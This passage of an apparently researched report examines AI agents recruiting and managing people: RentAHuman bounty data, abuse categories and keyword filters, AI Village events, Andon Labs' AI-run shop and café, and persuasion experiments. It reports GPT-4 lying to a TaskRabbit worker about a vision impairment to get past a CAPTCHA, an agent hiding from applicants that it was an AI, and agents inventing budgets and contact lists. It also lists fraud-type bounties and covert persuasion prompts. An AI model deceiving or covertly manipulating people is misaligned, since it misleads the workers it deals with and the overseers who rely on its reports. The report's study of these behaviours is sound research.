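The amount of work done is harder to establish. The home page counts profiles, countries and the publications that have featured the site, but not completed tasks. The best early evidence comes from the 303 bounties that Mehta and Deshkumar downloaded on February 20, 2026, which were all the public ones they could retrieve. One bounty can have places for hundreds of people, and these had 12,049 places in total. The home page advertised "12,049 total bounties" on the same day, so it was apparently counting places, which made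 the market look forty times as large. Even by that count, there was only one place for every 45 registered workers.

Requesters had filled 0.8% of the places, or about 100, according to the paper's table. The paper's text gives 295, which would be 2.4%. The text also gives a higher number of applications, 50,953 compared with 29,953 in the table. The table is more reliable here because its figures for each posting channel add up to its total.

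By the table's figures, an application had roughly a one in 300 chance of success. The median pay was $25, so applying was worth about eight cents on average. Some requesters may have hired people without recording it, but the chance would still have been very low.

Reece Rogers, a reporter for WIRED, tried to find work on the site in its first days. He asked for $20 an hour, below the default rate of $50, and cut his rate to $5 after getting no messages on the first afternoon, according to Futurism's *Boss Moves*. Still no agent contacted him, and he began to apply for bounties himself. The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing* describes what followed. One bounty offered $10 to listen to a podcast and tweet about it, but he never got a reply. An agent called Adi offered $110 to deliver flowers and marketing material to the AI company Anthropic on behalf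 of a start-up. When Rogers hesitated, Adi sent him ten messages in 24 hours and also emailed him.

Rogers then took a job putting up flyers for 50 cents each. He was in a taxi to the pick-up point when his contact changed the location, and when he got there the flyers weren't ready. After two days he had earned nothing, and every job had turned out to be advertising for AI start-ups. Adi's $110 was by far the best offer Rogers had, but he was put off by the stream of messages, which take an agent almost no effort to send.

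His experience was apparently common. The German newspaper Die Zeit looked at profiles on the site and found that most had never been viewed, according to a summary on the company blog of Artificial Studio (2026). The newspaper also contacted hundreds of users, some of whom paid $10 a month for a "verification" that was supposed to show them to agents more often. None had ever received a job. Bounties, by contrast, had 568,948 views in the February data, so people were using the site to look for work, but very few agents were trying to hire them.

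Within a week of the launch, people looking for remote work were advertising themselves on the bounty board, which was meant for requesters, according to Futurism's *Jobless Men Keep Going*. This was still a problem in May, when YeckehZaare collected 981 listings from RentAHuman and a rival and found that 202 were promotions, offers of services or other posts that contained no task.

In his profile on *RentAHuman*, a page from Y Combinator, the start-up investor that backs the company, Liteplo says the site had $20,000 in monthly recurring revenue after two weeks. Recurring revenue usually comes from subscriptions, and if all of it came from people paying $10 a month, the site had 2,000 subscribers. Requesters had filled about a hundred places, worth perhaps $2,500 in total at the median price, so the workers may have paid the site more in those weeks than they earned through it.

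The applications are much better evidence of willing workers than the profiles are. Nearly 30,000 applications in about two weeks, or 99 per bounty, suggest that a requester who can pay could quickly find hundreds of people for a small online job. Finding people to map shop fronts in one city would be harder, because the profiles are spread over more than 100 countries.

### Who is behind a listing

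In *Hire a human*, an article in the Spanish newspaper El País, Liteplo says that "most listings are posted by humans who run or use agents" (Pérez Colomé, 2026). The article opens with a man who earned $70 for standing in a square in Budapest for two hours with a sign that read "An AI hired me for this job". The sign was misleading, because the person who hired him was Peter Weiler, a Hungarian artist who wanted to try the site.

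The site's own records show how each bounty arrived, and Mehta and Deshkumar used them to sort the 303 listings.

| Channel | Bounties | Applications | Places filled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Website | 204 | 21,393 | 1.1% |
| API | 52 | 4,906 | 0.4% |
| MCP | 47 | 3,654 | 0.3% |
| All | 303 | 29,953 | 0.8% |

The two software channels, API and MCP, account for 99 bounties, or 32.7%. Their share fell from about 39% in the first five days to 24.3% afterwards, which may mean early users were trying out a novelty.

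Many of the 99 look automated. Software-channel bounties were typically posted four minutes apart, compared with 34 minutes on the website. One MCP account posted 20 bounties under the names "User", "Claude" and "AnalogLabor", with a median gap of 28 seconds. Many titles were nearly identical.

None of this proves that an AI agent decided to hire anyone. A person with a list of twenty jobs and a short script would produce the same pattern. An AI agent might have posted what its user dictated, and anybody can call an account "Claude". But an agent that operates a web browser would appear in the records as an ordinary website user, so Mehta and Deshkumar reasonably treat 32.7% as a minimum for automated posting. The share of bounties that AI agents thought up themselves could be lower or higher than that.

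A few listings seem more likely to have come from AI agents. An account called "Bubo Dangerson" offered $90 for the design of a robot shell, with exact dimensions and screw positions, and explained, "I need a body." The listing received 31 applications. Another account, "Cursor Agent", shares its name with a coding assistant and posted seven bounties for software and design work. The assistant may have posted them without the programmer noticing. Either account could still belong to a person who is joking.

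The nearest thing to software directing a group was seven bounties from a system called GroundAssist. Workers were to phone a public library, confirm its opening hours and send the answer to a web address where a program would collect it. At least one of the addresses pointed back to whatever computer opened it, so the answer would never have left the worker's machine. A person who tested the listing would probably have noticed, so the mistake is good evidence of automation, but it also shows how far this system was from managing a crowd.

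Workers had no way to tell these cases apart. The site labelled the requester "human" on 300 of the 303 bounties, including all 99 that came through software channels. People who viewed a software-channel bounty applied 4.8% of the time, compared with 5.5% for website bounties. These application rates don't measure willingness to work for an AI system, since people couldn't see from the listing that they might be doing so.

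### Six kinds of abuse

Mehta and Deshkumar each read all 303 bounties and independently marked those that raised a security concern. They agreed in most cases, settled the rest by discussion, and sorted the abuse into six classes.

| Class | Bounties | Median pay | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance and verification | 12 | $10 | Finding a named person in San Francisco |
| Account fraud | 8 | $13 | Opening online accounts in bulk |
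| Social media manipulation | 5 | $1 | Following an account for pay |
| Referral and promotion fraud | 5 | $4 | Joining a cryptocurrency exchange through somebody's referral link |
| Posing as another person | 4 | $60 an hour | Attending job interviews under another person's professional profile |
| Getting around login checks | 1 | $60 | Helping with one-time codes |

The median price across all bounties on the site was $25, though the paper's abstract gives this as the median for these cases. Of the 35 classified cases, 30 belong to classes where the typical pay was $13 or less.

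The largest class is also the most debatable. Seven of its twelve bounties are the calls to the library. Another asked for a photograph of a glacier with its location attached. Mehta and Deshkumar also recorded a security concern in a request to meet a man at a door in Barcelona at exactly 19:30 with a cold soft drink. These tasks could be rehearsals for something worse, but as they stand they harm nobody, unlike opening a hundred accounts with a shared password.

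Even if all 35 count, they make up about 12% of the bounties. Mehta and Deshkumar cite research from 2011 and 2012 that found abuse in around 30% of jobs on Freelancer.com, where people hire other people. The definitions differ, so the comparison is rough, but it gives no reason to think that giving AI agents access made RentAHuman unusually prone to abuse.

Workers don't seem to have avoided the dubious jobs. A bounty for new email accounts drew 87 applications, one for help with login codes drew 79, and one from the requester who wanted a stand-in for job interviews drew 72. The average for all bounties was 99, though a few very popular ones probably inflate it. Some applicants may apply for everything without reading it, and applying is not itself a crime, but requesters with plainly suspicious jobs still had dozens of people to choose from.

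### Simple screening rules

Mehta and Deshkumar then tested whether a simple filter could have caught these bounties. They wrote seven rules that each search for certain words or apply a numerical threshold. The rules look for requests to create accounts, shared passwords, contact or payment outside the site, help with login codes, demands for secrecy or impersonation, paid following on social media, and many places at low pay. Together they flagged 52 of the 303 bounties, or 17.2%. The researchers themselves labeled 51 of these as abuse and one as harmless.

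One table counts 51 bounties as abuse, but the six classes in the other cover only 35, so at least 16 have no class. The tables support the claim that the rules flagged 52 bounties and that the researchers thought only one of them was harmless. They don't show what was wrong with the unclassified bounties.

The rule about many places at low pay flagged 35 bounties, more than any other rule, and produced the only error. It would probably also flag the shop-front map, which offered a thousand places at $2 each. The rule flags any requester who wants many people to do a small task for little pay, whether the purpose is a delivery map or a burglary. A flag is therefore a good reason for a moderator to ask what the work is for, but not to refuse it automatically.

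The figure of one false alarm in 52 also makes the filter look better than it is, because the researchers wrote the rules after labelling the bounties, tested them on the same bounties, and did not count obvious test posts and spam as mistakes. Word searches can do much worse on labels made by other people. YeckehZaare's word-matching program, which was built for a different task, found only 10.4% of the listings that human readers said required proof of identity. Mehta and Deshkumar accept that a careful poster could reword a request to get past their filter, and they call the filter a minimum.

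In February the site apparently lacked even this minimum. Bounties that openly asked for a hundred accounts stayed up until they ended, and several problematic listings carried the site's "certified" badge. The volume of work can't explain this, because after the first week requesters posted only about 10 to 15 bounties a day, which one person could have read quickly. Y Combinator's page lists a team of three, who presumably prioritized other work. RentAHuman may have tightened its checks since then, but neither study tested whether it has.

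### Proof burden

The price on a listing also doesn't show what the listing asks workers to submit, reveal or do to prove that they did the job. YeckehZaare calls this the "proof burden".

Two people read each of the 981 listings and recorded 13 features, and a third settled their disagreements. Eleven features are kinds of evidence, such as a photo, a receipt or a phone call. The other two are physical action and repeated checks on separate occasions. YeckehZaare excluded posts that were not tasks, which left 779 listings. Besides the requests for photos and proof of identity, 48.5% of these listings required physical action, 24.4% involved the worker's account on another service, and 19.4% required repeated checks.

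YeckehZaare also scored each listing from 0 to 5. A bounty that asks for a photograph starts at 2 and gains a point if the worker has to act in the physical world, so the shop-front job would score 3. If the company also wanted proof of the photographer's location, the starting score would rise to 4. The job would then gain one point for combining physical action with proof and another for asking for more than one kind of evidence, for a total of 6, which the scale caps at 5. Asking for one more piece of data would therefore raise the job's score from 3 to 5, and the company could still offer $2.

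Of the listings, 56.2% scored 4 or 5, which YeckehZaare calls "severe", but the points reflect the researcher's judgement rather than measured harm. No workers took part in the study, and some people may mind a video of their face far more than a visit to a shop. The high scores also cover 154 different combinations of requirements, so a worker choosing between two bounties would learn more from a list of what each one demands, which the site could easily display.

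Of the 779 listings, 404 were already cancelled, so many of these burdens may never have fallen on anyone.

### Whether agents ask for more than people do

By May, the site's labels were slightly more informative. Of the 779 listings, 676 were labelled as posted by a human, 72 by an agent or bot, and 31 by "other". The agents' listings seemed more demanding. Three quarters of them required physical action, compared with 44.7% of the humans' listings, and 38.9% required repeated checks, compared with 17.3%. The share with a score of 4 or 5 was about the same in both groups.

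The 72 agent listings came from only 20 displayed names, and one name accounted for 36 of them. Without those 36, the share of agent listings with repeated checks falls from 38.9% to 8.3%, below the human share. Most of the apparent difference between agent and human listings therefore came from one requester, or from several who used the same name. That name also appears on 13 listings labelled human, so the label may be inconsistent even within one account.

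YeckehZaare found a steadier difference by combining three features. At least one of physical action, proof of location or repeated checks appeared in 75.0% of agent listings and 55.3% of human ones, and the gap remained when the dominant name was excluded. But YeckehZaare chose this combination after seeing the data. There are 286 ways to pick three of the 13 features, and some will show a gap by chance. The mix of jobs also differed. Research fieldwork, which requires going somewhere, made up 41.7% of agent listings and 7.8% of human ones. When fieldwork is excluded and listings are compared within the same category, the odds of having at least one of the three features are 1.9 times as high for agent listings, but the plausible range of 0.8 to 4.3 includes 1, which would mean no difference.

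YeckehZaare therefore presents the result as a hypothesis for a new study. It is plausible because an agent can't walk past the shop to check, so it may ask for more evidence instead. Testing it would require many more independent requesters and a better way to tell which are AI systems, since the labels come from the users or the platform and nobody verifies them.

### Rivals

Other companies have built similar marketplaces, with even less activity. In May, YeckehZaare found one listing on Human Pages and none on GoHireHumans. In August, Human Pages had no open listings and GoHireHumans had four. An Indian site, ai2hum, says it has paid out 1,700 so far, presumably in rupees, which would be about $20. One of the jobs was holding a promotional sign at a cricket stadium. The same page offers a prize of 8,300 rupees, nearly five times the site's reported payouts, for the best answer to what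 AI can never do.

WorkFunder's *Bounties API*, the documentation of another rival, includes an example bounty for a branch of a coffee chain. The requester pays $75, of which the worker gets $60 and the site keeps $15. The worker has three attempts to supply an acceptable photo. The design is sensible and would suit the shop-front map very well, but the example is not evidence that anyone has used it.

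The technology is evidently easy to copy. RentAHuman has attracted hundreds of thousands of people and its competitors have not, probably because it got publicity first. All these marketplaces lack requesters, though the spread of AI agents that can spend money may change this. RentAHuman says on Y Combinator's page that it already collects data for AI and robotics companies and has run experiments such as a laundromat managed by an AI system. AI agents have also managed staff outside these marketplaces, in shops and offices where people already worked or could be hired in the usual way.

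### A ten-minute walk in Porto

Pérez Colomé describes one bounty that paid €9 (about $10) for walking slowly in circles for ten minutes in the square in front of the city hall in Porto, Portugal. The worker had to be considerate, keep entrances clear and record a video. Someone completed the task, although the listing gave no reason for it.

The task may have been a joke, an artwork or a way of collecting video to train software. The worker, like the people who photographed buildings for Premise, could not tell what the task was for.

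The bounty board is public, and both research teams collected its listings without logging in. If a hundred bounties had sent people to the same square at the same hour, anyone who read the whole board could have noticed. Direct bookings and private messages between requesters and workers don't appear there, and only the site's operator might be able to see them.

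## AI agents that recruited and managed people

Besides posting an offer, directing people involves finding willing workers, telling them what to do and when, checking the results, and dealing with questions and refusals. On RentAHuman, it is often unclear whether an agent or a person did any of this. A few experiments provide clearer evidence because they include records of what the agents did and where they needed help.

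### GPT-4 and the TaskRabbit worker

In the best-known early case, before GPT-4's release in March 2023, OpenAI let the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, test whether the model could acquire resources and operate on its own. In one task, GPT-4 needed to get past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated programs. It messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people for odd jobs, for help. The worker asked, half joking, whether it was a robot. The researchers had told GPT-4 to reason out loud, and it wrote that it should hide that it was a robot and make up an excuse. It then claimed to have a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle, according to the system card that OpenAI published with the model.

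GPT-4 had more help than most retellings mention. It could not use a web browser, so a researcher carried out its commands by hand and described the pages to it. The researcher also suggested TaskRabbit. GPT-4 wrote the messages and came up with the lie itself. ARC concluded that the version it tested could not sustain itself without human help.

The test is now mostly of historical interest because it involved one short exchange with one person and the model is several generations old. Current agents operate browsers themselves, and some marketplaces let them hire people openly, so they no longer need a researcher to act for them or have to pretend to have a disability to get a small job done.

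### AI Village's first event

In AI Village, a public demonstration run by the group AI Digest, AI agents work towards a shared goal. Each agent has its own computer and internet access, and the agents talk to each other and to visitors in a group chat. In 2025, four agents decided to write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person. According to AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap*, they worked two hours a day for 26 days, and 23 people came to the celebration in a San Francisco park on June 18.

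Finding a venue was the hardest part. The agents sent eight emails to venues in those 26 days. One venue cost $7,500, but the agents had no money, and the budget they were working from was one that OpenAI's o3 had invented. They couldn't make phone calls, although o3 insisted that it could. A visitor to the chat offered to phone the Oakland library, then pointed out that the agents could book online. By day 20, AI Digest's staff had asked them to drop the search and pick a park.

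Then o3 invented a mailing list of 93 people and told Claude Sonnet 3.7 to look it up. Sonnet created an empty file with a matching name, and all four agents spent four days trying to recover its contents while visitors kept telling them the list had never existed. Claude Opus 4, which joined the project late, tried to rebuild the list from its mailbox and ended up with the addresses of the agents and the helpdesk. The false claim spread because the agents tended to accept each other's claims and save them to memory.

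They did better when they asked individuals for a favour. The event needed a host, so Opus emailed two people who had signed up to attend, and both said yes. Meanwhile, Larissa Schiavo had volunteered in reply to a post by Sonnet on Twitter, and she got the job. All three were already interested in the project, so their responses are weak evidence of how strangers would respond.

At the event, Schiavo read out the story and the guests voted on how it should continue. Opus tried to order cheese pizza for them, and a few minutes later three cheese pizzas arrived, but they were leftovers from an unrelated running group nearby. Anyone who saw only the request and the pizzas would have wrongly concluded that Opus could order food.

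### The second event

On June 8, 2026, AI Digest asked four newer agents, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Kimi K2.6, to organise an event, which they held five days later. More than 70 people signed up and 15 came, according to AI Digest's *Village Echoes*. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote *Village Echoes*, a summary that carries a warning about inaccuracies, so some details may be wrong.

This time Schiavo, an experienced organiser, was there to help from the first day. She offered the agents two venues, they chose one with room for about 150 people, and she signed the rental agreement. She did the shopping, collected the printing and tested the equipment in the room. Two of her friends helped on the night. AI Digest advertised the event in its newsletter.

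The agents did most of the planning. They wrote schedules, signs and instructions for volunteers, and Opus noticed a wrong street number before it appeared on every flyer. A fifth agent, Claude Fable 5, worked through the materials as an imaginary shy guest who would not ask for help, and found out-of-date times on a sign and an activity that could leave that guest stuck. Opus also told Schiavo what to do when she asked for instructions for running the show, putting them at the top of her to-do list.

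The agents were worse at live coordination. Opus took 69 seconds to respond to its first cue, and Kimi missed its cues twice. The agents could also barely tell what was happening in the room. When a guest held a coat hanger up to the camera, one agent called it a utility knife, another a strap or a piece of cloth, and the third a blank white rectangle.

Attendance is a poor measure of either group of models' ability to organise an event. The newer models drew fewer people, but they had five days instead of 26, and an event organised by AI was no longer a novelty. However, they also had a professional to solve the problem that their predecessors couldn't solve. The number of sign-ups would have been even more misleading, since only about one in five people who signed up came.

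### Hiring staff for Andon Market

Andon Labs, a San Francisco start-up that tests AI agents in real businesses, gave an agent called Luna the job of managing employees. The company said, in an account quoted by blooloop, that it signed a three-year lease on a shop in the city and let Luna do "whatever it wanted with it". Luna had $100,000, a corporate card, internet access and an instruction to make a profit. The shop, Andon Market, opened in April 2026 and sells books, candles, prints and games. The rent is $7,500 a month, according to The Hustle's *What happens when your AI boss is kinda dumb?*. If the rent came out of Luna's budget, it alone would use up the $100,000 in just over 13 months.

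Within five minutes of starting, Luna had created profiles on LinkedIn, Indeed and Craigslist and published a job advertisement, according to Claw Times, which cites Andon Labs' blog. The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* (2026) reports that Luna interviewed applicants by phone and offered some of them work after a single call of five to 15 minutes. It turned down computer science students who had applied out of curiosity, because they had no retail experience. Most reports say it hired two people, though Pirate Wires mentions three.

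Luna did not always tell applicants that it was an AI unless they asked. It said that mentioning this in the advertisement would "likely deter good applicants". daily.dev's *We gave an AI a 3 year retail lease in SF*, a summary of Andon Labs' launch post, also describes the nondisclosure as deliberate. Luna's explanation is evidence of manipulation if hiding a fact counts as manipulation when the fact would have changed the worker's decision. Claw Times says that both employees were hired without being told. That is hard to reconcile with a policy of answering honestly when asked, unless neither of them asked.

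Andon Labs opened a café in Stockholm and put an AI agent, Mona, in charge. Mona offered one barista more pay than the candidate had requested and agreed to raises for others before they had started work, according to Huxiu's *好想让AI 来取代我的老板，立刻，马上* (2026), a detailed retelling of Andon Labs' report on its two AI bosses. High pay makes it easy to recruit people, but it doesn't help a business make a profit.

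### Rotas, orders and a pair of mugs

The day after the shop opened, Luna lost the staff rota and emailed every employee to ask whether somebody could come in. It also ordered 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff bathroom and put 999 of them on the shop floor. It tried to hire a painter in Afghanistan to paint the shop front. Mona ordered 120 eggs for a café with no stove and suggested cooking them in a high-speed oven, but the staff told it the eggs would probably explode. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) reports that the baristas began to display Mona's stranger purchases on a shelf they called the "Hall of Shame".

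In these cases the employees noticed the mistake and could work around it, but that was harder when Luna had not given them the authority. The Next Web reports that two visitors from a Boston hospital's digital psychiatry division tried to buy mugs in June. Customers were supposed to order from Luna over a telephone in the shop, but Luna was offline, and the employee on duty could not take cash, a card or an online payment because nobody had authorised it. The visitors then exchanged emails with Luna for about two weeks, receiving payment links that failed and contradictory instructions, and the mugs were broken when they arrived.

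### Checking work and enforcing rules

Luna ran the shop through security cameras, email and a phone line, according to The Next Web, so it had a good view of its staff. But it rarely acted on this information. Luna and Mona approved all 26 leave requests they received, according to Huxiu. One of Luna's employees asked for a day off to attend a friend's graduation, then offered to work after all when nobody else could take the shift. Luna insisted on the leave, and the shop stayed closed.

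Another employee wanted to work every day in May to save for a car. Luna asked a few questions and agreed, but Andon Labs' staff had to overrule it because local law limits how many days in a row people can work. Luna was evidently trying to be kind, as it was when it let an employee go to a graduation. The second case is more worrying because the employee had asked for something the law is meant to protect workers from.

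In August 2026 Andon Labs announced that Luna was, as far as the company knew, the first AI boss to fire a human employee. The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026) quotes the company as saying "we had to remind her to act". The employee had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna's handbook called for a formal warning after three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days, but Luna had forgotten the handbook. According to TechFeed, it had recorded only six of the 17 late arrivals, though even those would have justified a warning if three fell within 30 days.

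Andon Labs' staff told Luna to search its memory for the rules and to consider whether the employee was "really the right fit". Luna recommended a warning. The staff then said they had already spoken to the employee several times and given a formal warning. Luna looked up the other problems, which included unanswered messages and $23 of snacks bought on the company card, and recommended dismissal. People at Andon Labs reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

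The episode is weak evidence that an AI agent will discipline people on its own initiative, because Luna chose dismissal only after its human overseers had raised the question in a way that hinted at the answer and supplied the fact that made dismissal consistent with the rules. The lateness probably did justify the decision, and Andon Labs' cofounder Lukas Petersson said that a human manager would have made it much sooner.

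Employees disagreed about what working for Luna was like. One told Pirate Wires that it was "the easiest job I've ever had", because the boss was "a damn near non-entity". Ynetnews' *AI agent put in charge of human workers* reports that others called the experience "nauseating and disgusting".

### The people behind Luna

A post on the shop's website in Luna's name, *On Running a Real Business*, misleadingly says that if the shop fails, the failure will be Luna's and not that of "a team of engineers pulling levers behind a curtain". Petersson and his cofounder Axel Backlund signed the lease, and Moneywise reports that their operations team still approves significant purchases. Petersson said Andon Labs would step in if Luna made an illegal or unethical decision, as the company did over the month without a day off.

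Andon Labs is also the legal employer of the shop's staff and guarantees their pay. It says nobody's livelihood depends on an AI's judgement alone. A commenter on Hacker News objected that this can't be true if Luna can fire people, unless humans vet its decisions. The dismissal in August showed that humans do vet them, at least for a decision of that size. This vetting protects the workers, but it also means the experiment has not shown how the shop would run if Luna had the final say.

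Andon Labs benefits from publicity, and Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, sees no clear purpose for the shop except to market the company. That is a good reason to doubt that the "first firing" was a milestone. It is a weaker reason to doubt the stories of lost rotas and unenforced rules, because they make the product look bad, although funny failures also attract attention.

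The shop's one stated goal was to make a profit. Luna predicted in April that it would do so within three months, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. The founders thought this unlikely, and by August it had not happened. According to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), an SFGATE reporter who visited in September found no customers, and the shop was losing money fast. The Hustle found that the café in Stockholm was also struggling to make a profit, although it passed a Swedish labour inspection, according to Fortune (2026).

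### Whether newer models manage people better

In June 2025 the agents in AI Village could not phone a library. Less than a year later, Luna was interviewing job applicants by phone. Some of this progress came from better models and some from better tools, since Andon Labs provided a phone line and AI Village's agents would have had to build one. The effects of models and tools are also hard to separate in Project Vend, an earlier experiment in which Andon Labs and Anthropic had an agent called Claudius run a small shop in Anthropic's office. At first Claudius lost money and claimed to be a human in a blue blazer. In the second phase it had both a newer model and software for tracking customers and stock. Revenue improved, but Anthropic still found the agent worryingly naive about contracts and impostors.

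Andon Labs separated the two causes by replaying some of Luna's saved situations with other models. In the replay of the dismissal, the most advanced models reached the same decision as Luna, while weaker ones were more hesitant. This could mean that stronger models have better judgement. If the replays included the staff's leading question, it could also mean that stronger models are better at noticing and following the staff's hint.

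Two other replays, of 21 runs each, gave mixed results. When an employee asked to work for a whole month without a break, the models refused in two thirds of the runs, but Huxiu reports that the reason was tiredness and not the law. The other replay concerned an applicant whom Andon Labs' staff had to talk Luna out of hiring. He had missed his first interview, and his CV listed more than 15 jobs in one block of text. The models recommended hiring him in all 21 runs, and in 15 they treated the muddled CV as a sign of experience.

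It is also uncertain which model Luna was using when it recommended the dismissal. The Star and TechFeed name Claude Opus 4.8, and The Next Web names Claude Sonnet 4.6. Andon Labs may have switched models during the experiment, so Luna's earlier mistakes may not reflect what the later model could do.

Some of Luna's weaknesses would matter less in an agent that commissions micro-tasks. To have someone photograph one shop front, it doesn't need to draw up a rota or remember for months that the person was late. Leniency would still cost it money. Staff in Anthropic's office talked Claudius into selling them tungsten cubes at a loss, and Wall Street Journal reporters manipulated another of Andon Labs' vending agents into giving away its entire stock. An agent that approved photographs as readily as Luna approved leave would soon be paying for pictures copied from the internet.

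Andon Labs has also had an AI agent hire and pay a person for a single task. Progkids, a coding school's website, reports that the instructions were clear, the payment was fast and the worker was satisfied. It says this was partly because such jobs already require so little contact between the two sides that using an AI coordinator changed almost nothing. The result fits the longer experiments, in which the agents could write an advertisement or instructions within minutes and had most of their trouble in the following weeks, though one satisfied worker is very little evidence.

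## Experiments on whether conversation with AI moves people to act

Luna and Mona paid their staff, as nearly every requester so far has done. An AI system that could persuade people to do small jobs for free would save the money and leave no payments to trace. Since 2025, researchers have tested this kind of persuasion by having language models ask people to sign petitions, give to charity or choose a product, and counting how many did.

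Earlier experiments mostly measured opinions. The largest, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), tested 19 language models on 707 political issues with 76,977 participants. Such work shows that chatbots can change the opinions people report, but a requester would want to know whether chatbots can also get people to act.

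### Why a changed opinion is weak evidence

Moving a slider from 50 to 60 takes a participant almost no effort, while signing takes a minute and a real name, and donating takes money. Many people also hold opinions they never act on. Someone who already thinks farmers should treat pigs better may never have signed anything about it, so a conversation could produce a signature without changing that person's opinion. Another conversation might turn a firm opponent into a mild one, which would be a large change on the scale, but the person still wouldn't sign.

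To measure actions, researchers have to give people a real chance to act and count how many do. They also need a control group, because some people would have acted anyway. Assigning people at random makes the groups similar on average, so any later difference is probably due to the conversation. In most of these experiments, the control group also talks to a chatbot, but about something unrelated, in case chatting itself makes people more generous. Outside a survey, researchers can sometimes use public records to check who acted, as they did in Facebook's voting experiment.

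### Signing a real petition

*Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two such experiments, run in September 2025 and March 2026. The researchers recruited 14,779 UK adults through Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in research. Some took part in both experiments, so there were 17,950 responses in total.

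Each participant got one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as child poverty, facial recognition and the treatment of pigs. They then chatted for about seven minutes with a model such as GPT-4.1 or Claude Opus 4.6, which was instructed to get them to sign without revealing this aim. About a fifth of participants were in the control group and discussed a neutral subject instead, such as recycling or antibiotics.

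Afterwards, everyone could sign. To do so, they had to go to a separate page, enter their full name and email address, agree to receive updates from the organisation and press a button. The researchers counted only people who completed every step, and they passed the signatures on to the real petitions.

| Act | Effect in 2025 | Effect in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Signing the petition | +12.8 percentage points | +19.7 percentage points |
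| Directing charity money to the petition's sponsor and not elsewhere | +11.3 percentage points | +6.1 percentage points |
| Donating from a bonus | +4.9% of the bonus | not measured |
| Clicking up to 100 times to raise money | +2.3 clicks | not measured |

The clicking task was the only one that took sustained effort. Each click earned the sponsor 3 pence, so the conversation raised about 7 pence more per person. Even this small effect is uncertain, because it isn't statistically significant when the petition on child poverty is excluded. The four acts aren't on a common scale, but the pattern suggests that a chatbot can persuade people to take a brief action more easily than to keep working at a task.

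The rise from 12.8 to 19.7 points can't be attributed to better models alone, because the second experiment also used different petitions and new persuasion strategies. Giving people facts about the issue, a strategy used in both experiments, raised signing by about 12 points in the first and 16 in the second, so the new strategies can't explain the whole rise. Differences in models, petitions and participants could all have contributed to the rest.

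Everyone rated their support for the petition before the conversation, so the control group knew about it, but nobody had given them reasons to sign it. The effect therefore includes the influence of information people could have got from a good leaflet, and the experiment can't show how much the conversation itself added.

### Changing minds and prompting action

Hackenburg and colleagues also measured how much people's support for each petition changed. They found no sign that the versions of the chatbot that changed opinions most also collected the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across the 15 combinations of model and conversation type in the first experiment, and 0.18 across the eight strategies in the second. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two effects rise together perfectly, and 0 that they are unrelated.

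Each data point in these correlations is a chatbot rather than a person, and there were few chatbots. With 15 data points, a measured correlation of 0.05 is compatible with a true value anywhere between about −0.5 and 0.5. With eight, the range is wider. The strategies also had similar effects on signatures, raising them by 16.2 to 23.7 points, which makes any correlation harder to detect. So the correlations alone are weak evidence that the two effects are unrelated.

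The results for factual information are more convincing. In the first experiment, giving people facts about the issue raised support for the petition nearly three times as much as the varied strategies it was compared with, but produced about the same number of signatures. In the second, giving facts was the best strategy for changing opinions and the worst for getting signatures. Participants who said they had learned a lot had also changed their minds more, but the chatbots that taught people the most did not collect more signatures.

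This may be because opinions and actions changed in different people. Opinions moved mainly among people who had not supported the petition beforehand, while the extra signatures came mainly from those who had. This analysis was exploratory, but the result makes sense, since a supporter only needs a reason to sign now, while an opponent would first have to change their mind. A requester that wants action would therefore do better to find people who already agree than to convert those who don't. Shor's network did something similar in Moldova by recruiting at his allies' protests.

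How the chatbot asked mattered less. One strategy, based on Freedman and Fraser's foot-in-the-door experiments, led people from shared values to a stated intention and then to a pledge. It raised signing by 20.6 points, compared with 19.7 across all eight strategies. Getting people to plan when and how they would sign raised it by 21.2 points. The most effective chatbot, which could choose freely among all the techniques, raised it by 23.7 points.

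*The Bots of Persuasion* (Genç, Niforatos and colleagues, 2026), a smaller experiment, also found a mismatch between feelings and behaviour. In it, 360 people talked about a charity with chatbots of different personalities. People trusted the pessimistic chatbots less and felt worse after talking to them, yet tended to give more. The chatbot's overall personality had no clear effect on donations, so this tendency may not hold up in a larger sample.

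### A contest with professional fundraisers

Even a large effect might be unremarkable if a person could achieve the same. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with human persuaders in four experiments, three of which measured opinions. AI models changed opinions by 8.2 points more than ordinary people did, 5.6 more than the winners of a persuasion tournament, 5.9 more than professional canvassers and 4.6 more than elite debaters, including four world champions.

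Speed seems to explain much of this. The debaters wrote replies of about 54 words and spent a minute and a half on each, while the models wrote almost 300 words in under a second. When the researchers slowed the models and shortened their replies to match the debaters, their advantage over debaters with extra coaching disappeared.

The fourth experiment measured donations to Save the Children. The researchers hired 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised money for the charity from 2016 to 2023, and paid them £140 an hour, with prizes for the best. Participants chatted by text with a canvasser or with Claude Opus 4.6, without being told which. A control group discussed a non-political subject with an AI model. Participants in all groups could then donate any part of a £1 bonus to the charity.

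Compared with the control group, people who talked to a canvasser gave 6.6 percentage points more of the bonus, and those who talked to Claude gave 21.3 points more. The difference between the two groups was 14.7 points, or 14.7 pence per person. The share who gave anything was only 6.0 points higher with Claude than with the canvassers, and much of the difference came from donors giving larger amounts.

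The contest may not have been a fair test of the canvassers' usual skills, because they had to type, could not paste in prepared text, and could not use a friendly face or tone of voice. The £1 limit also prevented the experiment from measuring most of what a good fundraiser can do. AppcoUK's earlier work for the charity raised £824,297 from 22,583 donors, or about £36.50 each, and those donors gave their own money rather than money a researcher had just handed them. The result is good evidence that AI is better at asking for small sums by text, but it doesn't show who would raise more on a doorstep.

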